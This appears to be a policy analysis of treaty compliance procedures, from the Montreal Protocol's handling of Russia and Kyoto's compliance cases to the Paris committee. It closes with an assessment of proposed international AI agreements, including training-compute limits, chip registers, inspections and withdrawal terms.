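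The committee's early cases were mostly about missing data. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) found that questioning was enough when a failure was easy to correct. In 1993 the committee invited nine countries that had not reported the baseline figures used to measure their cuts. Six attended, and five countries supplied the figures at the meeting or shortly before it.

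Money had more influence on the harder cases. The treaty's Multilateral Fund paid developing countries to collect their data, and from 1994 governments could cut off funding to a country that still did not report its baseline. They made this threat to one country, Mauritania, and got almost immediate results. Victor concluded that the cooperative approach worked better with a "hard" edge, but that the formal list of measures had no effect on countries' behaviour. These findings are compatible because the pressure on Mauritania came from its dependence on the fund.

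### Russia's request for more time

Russia was the committee's hardest early case. According to the World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004), Russia made about 10 percent of the world's ozone-depleting substances in 1992 and was the main supplier to its region. Like other industrialised countries, it had to stop making and using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and several related chemicals by 1 January 1996, with limited exemptions. CFCs were common in refrigerators and aerosols. Russia had met its earlier limits mainly because its industry had collapsed.

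Russia warned the other governments in October 1994 that it might miss the phase-out deadline. In May 1995 it joined Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine in a statement about their likely noncompliance, and it wanted up to five more years. According to Werksman's *Compliance and Transition* (1996), Russia argued that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had ratified the treaty, and that the Soviet collapse was force majeure, an event beyond a state's control that excuses it from an obligation. The first argument was weak because in January 1992 Russia had itself ratified the amendment that contained the phase-out.

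Russia had a better case on funding. It was classed as an industrialised country, so it could not draw on the Multilateral Fund and was supposed to pay into it. By some measures its income per person was lower than that of Brazil, which qualified for help.

The five countries had addressed their statement to a working group of all the governments, but the Implementation Committee treated it as a self-report so that it could take up the case without an accuser. Russia didn't object, partly because the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund that could pay for projects in former communist countries, wanted the committee to approve Russia's compliance plan before the fund released more money. Kyoto countries had no comparable reason to report themselves.

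### Assistance, trade restrictions and a threat

The committee sent its recommendations to the Meeting of the Parties after failing to agree with Russia on monitoring and trade. The Meeting adopted them largely intact in December 1995. Russia objected and demanded a vote, but the secretariat said that under the Meeting's practice a single objection did not prevent a consensus.

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18* recommended international assistance for Russia but did not extend its deadline. It required annual progress reports and made payments depend on Russia settling any problems with the committee. It also allowed Russia to export the chemicals to industrialised members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries, but directed Russia to prevent resale.

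The decision implied a ban on exports to anyone other than these permitted customers, but it did not say so. Some developing countries that competed with Russia for the remaining legal market had wanted to exclude it altogether. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/31*, from 1997, records that from July 1996 Russia stopped exporting to all member countries except developing countries and the former Soviet group. It therefore lost only its trade with other industrialised countries, which had to give up the same chemicals by the same date. That probably cost Russia little, although it protested strongly. It argued that the Meeting had to try assistance and cautions before restricting trade, but the Meeting did not accept that the listed measures had to be used in order.

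| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1996 | The GEF approves $60 million for Russia, in three instalments |
| November 1996 | The Meeting finds Russia in noncompliance and keeps aid conditional |
| October 1998 | Russia signs a separate agreement on donor funding to close production |
| November 1998 | The Meeting cautions Russia and threatens further measures |
| 1999–2000 | Russia misses its interim targets |
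| 20 December 2000 | Russia closes CFC production |
| November 2002 | The Meeting confirms a complete phase-out, based on data for 2001 |

The 1998 decision, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26*, combined all three headings of the list. Russia's CFC consumption, weighted by the harm each chemical does to the ozone layer, had fallen from 20,990 tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996, and Russia had promised to reach 6,280 in 1999. As long as Russia kept its commitments, it would receive aid and be treated like a country in good standing. If it did not, the Meeting would consider measures to cut off the supply of CFCs.

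Russia missed its targets, but the Meeting did not carry out the threat. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/17*, from 2001, records the failure and recommends that Russia finish the work with international help. Russia had stopped producing CFCs by then, so a suspension would have achieved little.

### What brought Russia into compliance

Money was probably the main cause. The GEF project originally left out the factories that made the chemicals. The World Bank, which managed the project, concluded that users had little reason to switch while cheap supplies were available, and that producers would keep selling unless someone paid them to stop. Donors then put together $27 million to close production at seven enterprises, which brought the total for the GEF project and the closures to about $70 million.

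The production figures suggest that Russia's problem was partly one of incentives. Output of ozone-depleting substances rose from 14,196 weighted tonnes in 1998 to 28,975 in 2000, the last year before the closure. Producers could evidently respond to demand, and some may have been stockpiling.

Russia ended CFC production just under five years after the deadline, so in effect it got the extra time it had asked for. In return, other governments got a dated plan, regular reports and some control over how Russia spent the aid. The committee did not first have to decide whether Russia was unable or unwilling to comply, because combining aid with pressure suited either explanation. Under the Kyoto rules, a case like this would have gone to the enforcement branch, which had no money to offer.

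But the single committee explains only part of the result. The GEF controlled the money, and donors had a strong interest in closing the factories of such a large producer. Russia also had reason to stay in the treaty, because members could not trade the controlled chemicals with non-members and it would have risked losing customers if it withdrew. Canada faced no such trade restriction when it left Kyoto.

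The Montreal procedure was also more political than Kyoto's. Countries that competed with Russia helped write the restrictions on its exports, whereas Kyoto's negotiators kept the assembly out of most enforcement decisions. The ozone committee could adapt its response to each country partly because governments had so much discretion, which also let them pursue their own commercial interests.

Countries still report themselves under the procedure. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *List of implementation committee recommendations* includes a 2025 case in which Israel reported consuming 4.33 weighted tonnes of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a later group of controlled chemicals, in 2024, against a limit of 1.6 tonnes. The committee noted that Israel was preparing a plan to return to compliance.

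### The Paris Agreement's committee

Article 15 of the Paris Agreement established a committee to help countries carry out the treaty and to promote compliance. The committee is "expert-based and facilitative" and must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way, and its rules forbid it to impose penalties. It has twelve members: two from each of the five UN regions, one from the small island states and one from the least developed countries.

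The committee can open a case without a country's consent, but only over a failure to take a required procedural step:

- submitting and maintaining a climate plan, known as a nationally determined contribution
- submitting the mandatory reports on emissions, progress and, for developed countries, support given to others
- taking part in a session where other governments ask questions about its progress
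- for developed countries, reporting every two years on the climate finance they expect to provide

In these cases the committee checks whether the country has taken the step and does not judge the content of a plan or report. It needs the country's consent to take up "significant and persistent inconsistencies" between a report and the reporting rules. A country can also refer itself to the committee, and the committee can examine problems that affect many countries. One country can't bring a case against another, so the Paris rules would not have allowed South Africa's 2006 complaint.

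Even a procedural duty can be hard to apply. According to PAICC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026), committee members disagree about which countries are "developed" and therefore have to report on future finance. Some would rely on how a country describes itself in its own report, and others on a list attached to the 1992 climate convention.

When a country has missed a required step, the Paris Agreement's committee can hold a dialogue with it, put it in touch with sources of money and expertise, recommend an action plan, or issue a finding of fact. The committee first consulted individual countries in autumn 2025, when four took part, according to UN Climate Change. It has no fund for helping countries, and it has held its consultations online because it lacked the money to meet in person.

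### The results up to 2026

New climate plans were due in February 2025. By early October of that year, 65 countries had submitted one. By 10 July 2026, 149 of the 194 member countries had done so, leaving 45 without a new plan. Oman published its plan soon afterwards, according to Changemakr Asia's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026). All 194 countries had some plan in force, because an earlier plan can still apply when its successor is late.

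Reporting was more complete. Of the 119 countries that had to submit a full set of reports by the end of 2024, 105 had done so. Reporting was optional for the least developed countries and small island states, and 28 of them had submitted a report.

*Mobilizing Paris Agreement compliance in the "Era of Implementation"* (2026), an analysis by the US climate policy organisation C2ES, credits the Paris Agreement's committee with a significant increase in compliance. The committee may have had this effect, since many countries answered its letters and explained their difficulties. But many of them may have been finishing late plans anyway, and nobody knows how many would have submitted one without a letter. Some countries also gave the committee a submission date and then missed it, as Monaco had done with Kyoto's facilitative branch.

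Twelve countries had not answered any of the committee's notifications, despite several reminders. Each was missing a climate plan, a progress report or both. In July 2026 the committee decided to invite them to a consultation at its next meeting, but its members disagreed about whether to name them. Naming them would not be severe, because the registry of climate plans is public and anyone can already see which countries have not submitted one. It would reveal only that a government had ignored the committee. The Kyoto Protocol's Compliance Committee named four late countries in its 2007 annual report.

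The committee scheduled that meeting for 1–4 September 2026 and planned to discuss naming the twelve in its annual report, depending on their response. It is unclear whether they attended or whether the committee named them.

### Why Paris has no enforcement branch

The Paris Agreement probably lacks an enforcement branch mainly because it set no binding emission limits for one to enforce. Kyoto's limits were binding, but under the Paris Agreement each country writes its own plan. The country must submit the plan and pursue policies aimed at achieving it, but it has no legal duty to reach the target.

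Governments also wanted a treaty that covered every country. Developing countries had been exempt from Kyoto's enforcement branch and had little reason to accept one that could rule against them. The United States had rejected Kyoto, and the Obama administration wanted an agreement it could join without a Senate vote. Binding emissions targets would have made that difficult. Canada's withdrawal from Kyoto had shown that an enforcement branch could not keep a reluctant country in a treaty.

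The best defence of leaving out penalties is that they would have made the targets weaker. A government that writes its own target and faces a penalty for missing it can promise less. Victor had seen a similar reaction in the ozone talks, where some countries that were unsure they could meet strict commitments resisted a stronger compliance procedure. A system without penalties may get more ambitious plans and more members. It doesn't guarantee membership, though, since the United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

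This defence is weaker for the procedural duties. A government can't make a deadline for submitting a plan easier by choosing a lower target, and the committee can do little when a government does not reply, as with the twelve silent countries. Under the ozone treaty, Mauritania supplied data because its funding was threatened, but the Paris committee has no similar threat. Other governments can't easily enforce these duties either. Friedrich (2003), in *Compliance with international law*, points out that retaliating in kind makes little sense when states share an atmosphere, because extra pollution harms every country, not just the violator.

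The strongest criticism concerns trading under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, which lets countries transfer emission reductions to one another. A seller with unreliable accounts can cause the same over-selling that Kyoto's enforcement branch was meant to prevent. Expert reviewers check these transfers, but the committee can take up persistent errors in a country's reports only if that country agrees. By July 2026 it was still working out how to decide which errors were serious enough to take up. Governments could have given an enforcement body power over the trading accounts alone and left the climate targets voluntary. Suspending a seller from trading would then have protected buyers without giving countries a reason to promise smaller cuts.

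## Whether the split separated incapacity from deliberate noncompliance

Eleven countries came before the enforcement branch, according to the UNFCCC's list of Kyoto cases. Ukraine and Kazakhstan each did so twice, for a total of thirteen proceedings. Most of these resulted from poor administration. Canada's decision to ignore its emissions limit was the one openly deliberate act of noncompliance, and it drew only a letter from the facilitative branch.

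### The cases compared

The likely causes in this table are judgements based on the evidence in each case. Times run from when the Committee received the question or, where that date is uncertain, from the review report.

| Case | Obligation | Stated cause | Likely cause | Branch | Time to final decision | Suspension | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen countries, 2006 | Reports on climate policy | Nobody asked | Mixed | Facilitative | 26 days; no decision on thirteen | None | Complaint lapsed |
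| Greece, 2008 | National system | Reorganisation | Neglected handover | Enforcement | 15 weeks | 210 days | System rebuilt |
| Canada, 2008 | Registry | Slow procurement | Late start | Enforcement | 9 weeks | None | Case dropped |
| Croatia, 2009 | Calculation of emissions limit | Different reading of the rules | Legal disagreement | Enforcement | 13 weeks | 804 days | Croatia accepted the lower limit |
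| Bulgaria, 2010 | National system | Unclear | Weak administration | Enforcement | 15 weeks | 221 days | System repaired |
| Monaco, 2010 and 2014 | Reports on climate policy | Unclear | Small administration | Facilitative | No decision | None | Monaco declined help |
| Romania, 2011 | Inventory and national system | None, then lack of money and staff | Weak administration | Enforcement | 15 weeks | 321 days | System repaired |
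| Ukraine, 2011 | National system | Unclear | Weak administration | Enforcement | 18 weeks | 149 days | System repaired |
| Lithuania, 2011 | National system | Problems with old system | Weak administration | Enforcement | 12–16 weeks | 308 days | System repaired |
| Canada, 2012 | Emissions limit | Treaty left out the largest emitters | Choice | Facilitative | No decision | None | Canada left the treaty |
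| Slovakia, 2012 | National system | Unclear | Probably weak administration | Enforcement | 13 weeks | None | Plan required |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Registry and final accounts | Abolition of an agency | Badly planned handover | Enforcement | Over 11 weeks | None | Units retired in 2017 |
| Monaco, 2018 | Inventory and national system | None in writing | Small administration | Enforcement | 23 weeks | None | New rule on data collection |
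| Kazakhstan, 2019 | Registry, inventory and national system | Unclear | Weak administration | Enforcement | 18 weeks | Not yet eligible to trade | Second case followed |
| Kazakhstan, 2020 | Much the same | Unclear | Weak administration | Enforcement | 19 weeks | Not yet eligible to trade | Further decision in 2023 |
| Liechtenstein, 2024 | Emissions limit | Staff changes and lost access | The same | Enforcement | 37 weeks | Ban on sales, without effect | Units retired in 2025 |

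Administrative weakness or neglect probably caused eleven of the thirteen enforcement proceedings. The exceptions are the proceedings against Croatia, which disputed the rules, and Canada, which could have started its registry sooner.

The list of countries also suggests that the problem was a lack of capacity. Seven of the eleven were former communist countries, and Monaco and Liechtenstein are among the world's smallest states. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom had the same reporting duties and never came before the enforcement branch. If governments had broken the reporting rules to hide excess emissions, most cases should have involved countries that were short of units. But Ukraine held about 4 billion units in late 2015, twice what it needed, according to *Ukraine in non-compliance with Kyoto Protocol*, a report by the carbon-market news service Carbon Pulse.

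The allocation rules explain why so many countries with weak administrations ended up before the enforcement branch. Canada's emissions case never reached that branch because Canada withdrew from the Protocol first, not because of the allocation rules.

### Monaco and Kazakhstan

Monaco is the closest thing to a test of the two branches, because both dealt with its reporting. The facilitative branch wrote to Monaco in 2010 and 2014 about overdue reports on climate policy, but Monaco never accepted its offer of help. In 2017, Monaco submitted its emissions inventory on 20 September, about five months after the usual deadline. Reviewers questioned its reporting and its national system, and the bureau sent the case to the enforcement branch, which was responsible for those subjects.

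According to UNFCCC's *Informal information note by the secretariat* on the case, Monaco did not file a written defence or request a hearing, though it joined the branch's meeting by web link. In August 2018 the branch declared Monaco in noncompliance and required a plan, but did not suspend it from trading. Monaco then sent seven progress reports. The branch closed the case in February 2021, after a new legal provision on data collection came into force.

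This took almost three years, but it led Monaco to change its law, which the letters had not done. The enforcement branch did not impose a suspension, so a likelier explanation for the difference is that it could require a plan and keep asking about it. The comparison is imperfect, because the letters concerned a different kind of report and Monaco might have changed its law anyway.

The enforcement branch achieved much less with the same powers in Kazakhstan's case. Kazakhstan had no emissions limit in the first commitment period, so it came late to the reporting rules. In 2019 reviewers reported that it had no registry and that its national system could not perform some required functions. The UNFCCC's *Informal information note by the secretariat* on Kazakhstan records that the government did not respond to the preliminary finding and sent its plan about three and a half months late. The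 branch asked for a revised plan, consulted experts on whether a draft Kazakh decree was adequate, and added its own recommendations. It accepted the plan on 28 July 2020.

Five weeks later the Committee received a second set of questions, based on a review of Kazakhstan's 2019 inventory. Kazakhstan still had no registry. The branch declared the country in noncompliance again in January 2021 and was considering its fifth progress report in 2023 (UNFCCC 2023).

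Exclusion from trading was a weak threat to Kazakhstan. According to InforMEA, a UN information service on environmental treaties, the enforcement branch found that Kazakhstan had not yet met the conditions for trading, so it had no trading rights to lose. Kazakhstan also lacked a registry, and a second declaration of non-compliance did not help it build one.

### Whether the Committee could have sorted cases by cause

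The bureau could have sorted cases by cause only if it knew the cause of each one, and governments were unreliable sources of that information. Romania denied having any difficulties until it had lost its case, and Monaco gave no written explanation.

Ukraine gave two accounts in 2016. Soon after the preliminary finding in June, Interfax-Ukraine's *Decision to remove Ukraine from Kyoto protocol has not been made* reported a statement by the environment minister, Ostap Semerak, that his ministry had refused in August 2015 to cooperate with the registry's administrator. In July, Ukraine told the branch in a written submission that the ministry had lacked the legal authority to pay for the registry. The first account describes a choice and the second an incapacity. Both may be partly true, and Semerak, who had taken office only that April, may have been willing to blame his predecessors.

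The enforcement branch did not have to decide whether noncompliance was deliberate or due to incapacity. In its final decision on Ukraine (UNFCCC 2016), it noted "the willingness shown by Ukraine" and the minister's appearance by video, but it still declared noncompliance and refused to refer the case to the facilitative branch.

Such conflicting accounts support the drafters' choice to assign cases to branches by obligation. But the causes often became clearer in the plans that countries wrote after a finding, when they had less reason to hide a weakness. Romania and Liechtenstein were more open then, though Greece was not. The Committee could have asked about the cause after the finding, when the answer could no longer help a country avoid it, and used the answer to decide what help to arrange.

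### What reviewers settled before a case began

Most problems never reached either branch. Expert review teams examined dozens of inventories a year. When they found a fault, they told the government, suggested how to correct it and allowed time to do so. A fault was supposed to become a question of implementation only if it remained unresolved, concerned a mandatory requirement and affected the country's commitments.

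Each part of this test left room for judgement. Reviewers had to decide, for instance, whether a partly corrected problem counted as solved. *The Desirability of Depoliticization* (Huggins, 2015), an article in the journal Transnational Environmental Law, cites the climate law scholar Alexander Zahar's view that weak drafting left it unclear which requirements were mandatory and which were only recommendations. The same fault could therefore lead to a suspension under one reading and a suggestion for the next year under the other.

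Reviewers also had some leverage because they could recommend adjustments to poor estimates. Gillenwater notes that these adjustments were "conservative", so a country could not expect to gain from bad data. A government that cooperated could avoid both an adjustment and a case before the Committee. Croatia, for example, lowered its 1990 emissions estimate during its review without any ruling.

The reviewers' discretion could also let a problem persist. Earlier teams had found many of the same weaknesses in Bulgaria's institutions and staffing and made recommendations, but none raised a question of implementation until 2010, the third year of the commitment period. Bulgaria then lost its trading rights until 4 February 2011 (UNFCCC, *Informal information note by the secretariat*, 2011).

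Huggins argues that reviewers had in effect taken over the facilitative branch's job. Kyoto's drafters had tried to take politics out of compliance by having independent experts apply fixed rules. But in the first commitment period, small teams of technical experts bypassed the branch and used what Huggins calls "ad hoc diplomatic and facilitative practices", which made the process less reliable and consistent.

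It also left countries without the procedural protections of a Committee proceeding, and an understanding reached during a review produced no ruling that another country could cite. Huggins would limit reviewers to technical and procedural work and leave facilitation to the facilitative branch. Huggins would want procedural safeguards for the reviews if later climate agreements continued to rely on reviewers without a committee to oversee them.

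The complaint about consistency is well supported, and Greece and Croatia had both made it in their own cases. According to the UNFCCC's review of the facilitative branch's experience, the branch's members agreed in 2012 that countries in similar positions should receive similar treatment.

The proposed remedy of taking facilitation away from the reviewers is less convincing, because it would probably have left countries with less help. Reviewers could spend a week with the people who compiled a country's figures, and the facilitative branch had neither the money nor the meeting time to do the same. A cheaper reform would have been for reviewers to publish their reasons whenever they found a breach of a mandatory rule but decided not to raise a question.

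### Scholars' assessments of the two branches

Two of the system's main defenders, Sebastian Oberthür and René Lefeber, helped to run it. Oberthür became chair of the enforcement branch in February 2008 (UNFCCC 2008), and Lefeber cast the only vote against the final decision on Greece. *Holding countries to account* (Oberthür and Lefeber 2010) reviewed the system after four years and described the layers of rules that governments had built on Article 18.

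Their *Das System der Erfüllungskontrolle des Kyoto-Protokolls*, published two years later in 2012, calls the compliance system a landmark in environmental governance. They thought no independent international body had previously reviewed governments' conduct in this way. In their view, the enforcement branch had shown in eight cases that it could deal with noncompliance effectively, and it was essential to reliable emissions accounts and the carbon market. The major weakness they identified was the failure to use the facilitative branch.

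Their experience gave them an unusually close view of the system, but also an interest in its reputation. They wrote in 2012, before the enforcement branch had ruled on any country's emissions. The later record supports their criticism more clearly than their praise. The facilitative branch remained marginal, while the enforcement branch needed two proceedings against Kazakhstan and took most of a year to decide Liechtenstein's case. They did recognise the damage Canada had done, writing of "heavy criticism of the compliance system as a whole" in a passage quoted by Huggins.

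The economist Scott Barrett was more sceptical. He had described withdrawal as one way to escape Kyoto's main penalty, and Canada later withdrew. Downs and colleagues' objection to the managerial view also applies to the enforcement branch's successes. Hiring people to compile an inventory costs a government far less than a deep cut in emissions, so a good record on reporting is weak evidence that the branch could have enforced a demanding limit. The branch found only one country, Liechtenstein, to have exceeded its limit, and that was because of a missed transaction.

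These are serious objections to Kyoto as a way of enforcing emission cuts. They are less damaging to the branch's work on reporting, which helped buyers whether or not the main penalty was credible.

### How much credit the enforcement branch deserves

Greece, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine, Lithuania and Monaco all had better reporting systems when their cases closed than when reviewers raised the questions. How much of this improvement the branch caused depends partly on when the repairs began.

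Canada, Lithuania and Liechtenstein had started repairs before the Committee received the question. Slovakia's system was working again by the August 2012 ruling, but the case stayed open until July 2013, according to the Climate Litigation Database. The procedure may have sped up or confirmed repairs in these cases, but it did not start them.

Romania's case is better evidence of an effect. UNFCCC's *Informal information note by the secretariat* (2012) dates the critical review report to 11 May 2011, and the government approved a larger inventory team that June and July. Greece also became much more forthcoming once its case reached the branch.

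The table leaves out the enforcement branch's possible deterrent effect. Governments knew that reviewers could refer them to the branch, and those that repaired their systems in time never became cases. Deterrence may have been the branch's most important contribution, since it would have applied to every country under review. But it is also the hardest to measure, because some of those governments would have made the repairs anyway.

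Suspension seems to have done Greece and Croatia little harm. It should have mattered more to countries with spare units to sell, but Ukraine's quick response is only weak evidence that it did. Ukraine, potentially a very large seller, had the shortest suspension in the table, and the Climate Litigation Database shows that it submitted its plan within two months of the final decision in October 2011. But Romania also had spare units and was suspended for more than twice as long, partly because of a slow review report.

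Governments may also have repaired their systems because they took the reporting rules seriously as law, or disliked a public finding against them. Monaco repaired its system without losing any trading rights, and Canada objected to two sentences in a decision that imposed no penalty. But meeting its emissions limit would have cost Canada billions of dollars, and concern for its reputation did not persuade it to do so.

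## What AI agreements and proposals provide for noncompliance

As of late 2026, no international AI agreement appears to have a body like Kyoto's Compliance Committee. The first binding treaty on AI leaves compliance to national authorities and to meetings of its member countries. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit it. Detailed rules on noncompliance exist only in proposals, most of which borrow from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

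### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Countries that join must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe.

The convention comes into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The European Union ratified on 15 May 2026, as the Council announced. This counts towards the five ratifications but not the three from members, because the EU is not a member. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still showed Canada and Japan only as signatories in mid-2026. It is unclear whether enough others had ratified by December to bring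 the convention into force.

Each country must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the convention to public authorities and deals with risks from private companies. The reports go to the Conference of the Parties, the assembly of member countries. The Conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret and apply the convention, and help countries settle disputes amicably.

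The convention has no compliance committee and no expert review teams, and nobody has the power to declare a country in noncompliance. Each country must instead set up its own independent oversight body with adequate powers and resources. The Conference can restrict a country's participation only if the Council has expelled that country or broken off relations with it for seriously violating the Council's basic principles, so a breach of the convention alone would not be enough.

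Governments could later amend the convention to add a committee, but the amendment would take effect only after every member country had accepted it. Unlike Article 18 of the Kyoto Protocol, the convention does not instruct governments to adopt compliance procedures.

A committee would have had limited use anyway. National defence is outside the convention's scope, countries need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and most research on systems not yet available for use is exempt. A government could therefore train a very powerful military system without breaching the convention. The duties that do apply are so broad that a committee would find it hard to rule on them. Biniaz gave a similar reason in 1999 for not enforcing developing countries' obligations under Kyoto.

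### Talks between governments

Most of the companies that develop the most advanced AI are in the United States and China. The two countries held talks in September 2026 that Roytburg (2026) describes as their first AI dialogue in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. In *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) considers a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but sees an opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

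The U.S. and Chinese presidents met in Washington on 25 September. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The next exchange is due in November. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence" dialogue because President Trump prefers that term for AI in general.

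Neither government accepted a limit that it could later break. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump intended to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". The incident channel could still help with one part of compliance by letting a government explain an alarming event before the other reacts. It is unclear what came of the November exchange.

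Governments at the United Nations have decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). These are forums for assessing evidence and exchanging views, and they have no treaty limits to apply.

### A draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed compliance clauses, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that considers superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) a threat to human survival. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China and open to other countries, but acknowledge that the political will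 for this does not yet exist.

The draft measures the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

| Activity | Obligation |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned, with the same possible exceptions |
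| Smaller training runs above 10²² operations | Report in advance and get written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) | Keep it in a declared facility, register it within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days |
| Moving AI chips | Give 14 days' notice and get approval |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Ban it or monitor it, depending on the type, and penalise violators under national law |

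These limits are demanding. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as much computation as they allow to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. Downs and colleagues would call this a deep agreement and expect it to need large penalties.

To establish the facts, an international agency called the Coalition Technical Body would receive the registers, monitor training and take whistleblowers' reports. It would pass everything it learned to the United States and China, which would also investigate with their own intelligence agencies. Any country could request an inspection of a suspected site. If the inspection went ahead, the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours, but it could reject individual inspectors.

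A country with a concern would first notify the country it suspected, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. If that did not settle the matter, an Executive Council could decide whether there had been a violation. The Council would initially have two members, the United States and China.

The five-day limit is much shorter than Kyoto's expedited procedure, which took about 15 weeks, but it may still be too long. Ten thousand H100 chips running at half their rated speed could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 56 hours. Scher and colleagues accept that the limit might have to be shorter.

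The voting rule is a more serious problem. Under Kyoto, an accused government had no veto of its own. Here, the Council would make all "proactive" decisions by consensus, and the draft does not exclude a member from voting on its own case. The draft expressly requires consensus for an inspection, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. It does not define "proactive", but if the word covers a finding of violation, either country could also block a finding against itself.

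The rule would therefore work much better against third countries than against the two with the most advanced AI. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as realistic because no agreement could work without both countries, and each would want to rely on its own intelligence gathering. The two might accept the draft for these reasons, but it would leave no impartial body to settle a dispute between them.

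**Consequences.** The Council could choose from several measures:

- require more monitoring or restrict a country's AI activities
- make the country give up AI hardware
- call for sanctions
- recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes

The draft lets any member take Protective Actions without waiting for the Council if it has credible evidence that someone is trying, or is about to try, to build superintelligence in breach of the rules. This applies whether or not the target has joined the agreement. Except in emergencies, the member would first have to try other means such as sanctions. It would also have to state its purpose publicly and stop once the threat had ended. The Council would review the action, but the United States or China could probably block a ruling against itself.

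Unlike Kyoto's penalties, these are strong enough to deter a government such as Canada's. But they create a risk that Kyoto did not, because a country could attack another on mistaken evidence before anyone else had checked it. Scher and colleagues reply that no treaty can stop a state from defending itself, and that explicit conditions may prevent abuse. States might indeed act anyway, but the draft also asks other members not to retaliate, which would reduce the consequences for a state that acts on weak evidence.

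The draft treats unauthorised development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a government could not easily claim it was a mistake. For other breaches, the Council could consider the cause when choosing a measure, but it would not have to ask about it.

The articles on training, chip registration, inspections and disputes do not offer money or staff to a government that cannot complete its chip register in time. Council members would pay for the regular budget, so poorer countries would not have to. Foreign monitors would accompany national authorities as they located and moved their chips, but mainly to check on the authorities.

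**Withdrawal.** A country would have to give 12 months' notice, the same period Canada gave under Kyoto. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and it could still face Protective Actions afterwards. Most countries would lose a great deal by leaving under these terms, but it is less clear who would enforce them against the United States or China. Scher and colleagues suggest that the two countries could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters, though their draft does not require this.

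The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let either founding member veto a change to the technical definitions. Article XIV of a related draft, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would allow such changes by a majority of the Executive Council.

### Proposals for an AI agency

Other proposals describe institutions in more detail than they describe cases of noncompliance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) recommends an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The new agency would set standards, monitor compliance and promote wider access to AI and its benefits.

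Belfield's agency would develop in stages from the network of national AI safety institutes. The institutes would first test models together and agree on common safeguards. They would then compare what companies published with the regulations and with independent findings, and finally try out inspections of data centres. This would let inspectors gain experience before their findings had serious consequences.

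*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes responding to a first failure to comply with mandatory repairs and closer monitoring. If the failure continued, the violator would lose its certification, which would restrict its access to the computing infrastructure covered by the rules.

Both measures resemble those of Kyoto's enforcement branch, but the proposal would allow time for repairs before a suspension, whereas the branch imposed the suspension when it found noncompliance. The extra time would suit a government with a weak administration, but an unsafe system could stay connected in the meantime. The proposal warns that diplomacy is slow compared with AI development and that companies might gain too much influence over the regulator.

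A third approach relies less on a committee's judgement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes a "pause button" for AI, with limits on training, a chip register, and licences that control whether chips can run. Withholding a licence could work without the violator's cooperation, much as Kyoto's suspensions from emissions trading did.

But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the international proposals depend on tools that are not yet reliable enough for regulation, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. Until they are, a compliance body would have to rely mostly on declarations, inspectors and intelligence agencies. Its members would often have to judge disputed evidence, which Kyoto's enforcement branch seldom had to do.

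The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would have a council make the main political decisions, a commission give scientific advice, an agency set standards and monitor countries, and a separate mechanism settle disputes. This is like Kyoto's separation of expert reviewers from the Committee that judged their findings, but the proposal does not separate help from penalties.

### Environmental treaties as models

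No published proposal seems to recommend Kyoto's two branches for AI, or a compliance committee like the Montreal Protocol's. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes research that draws on arms control treaties, the aviation regulator ICAO, the climate science panel and financial standard-setters, among others. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish centre for research on nuclear disarmament, compared inspection arrangements in 33 arms control treaties and expects that an AI treaty will need to combine existing models.

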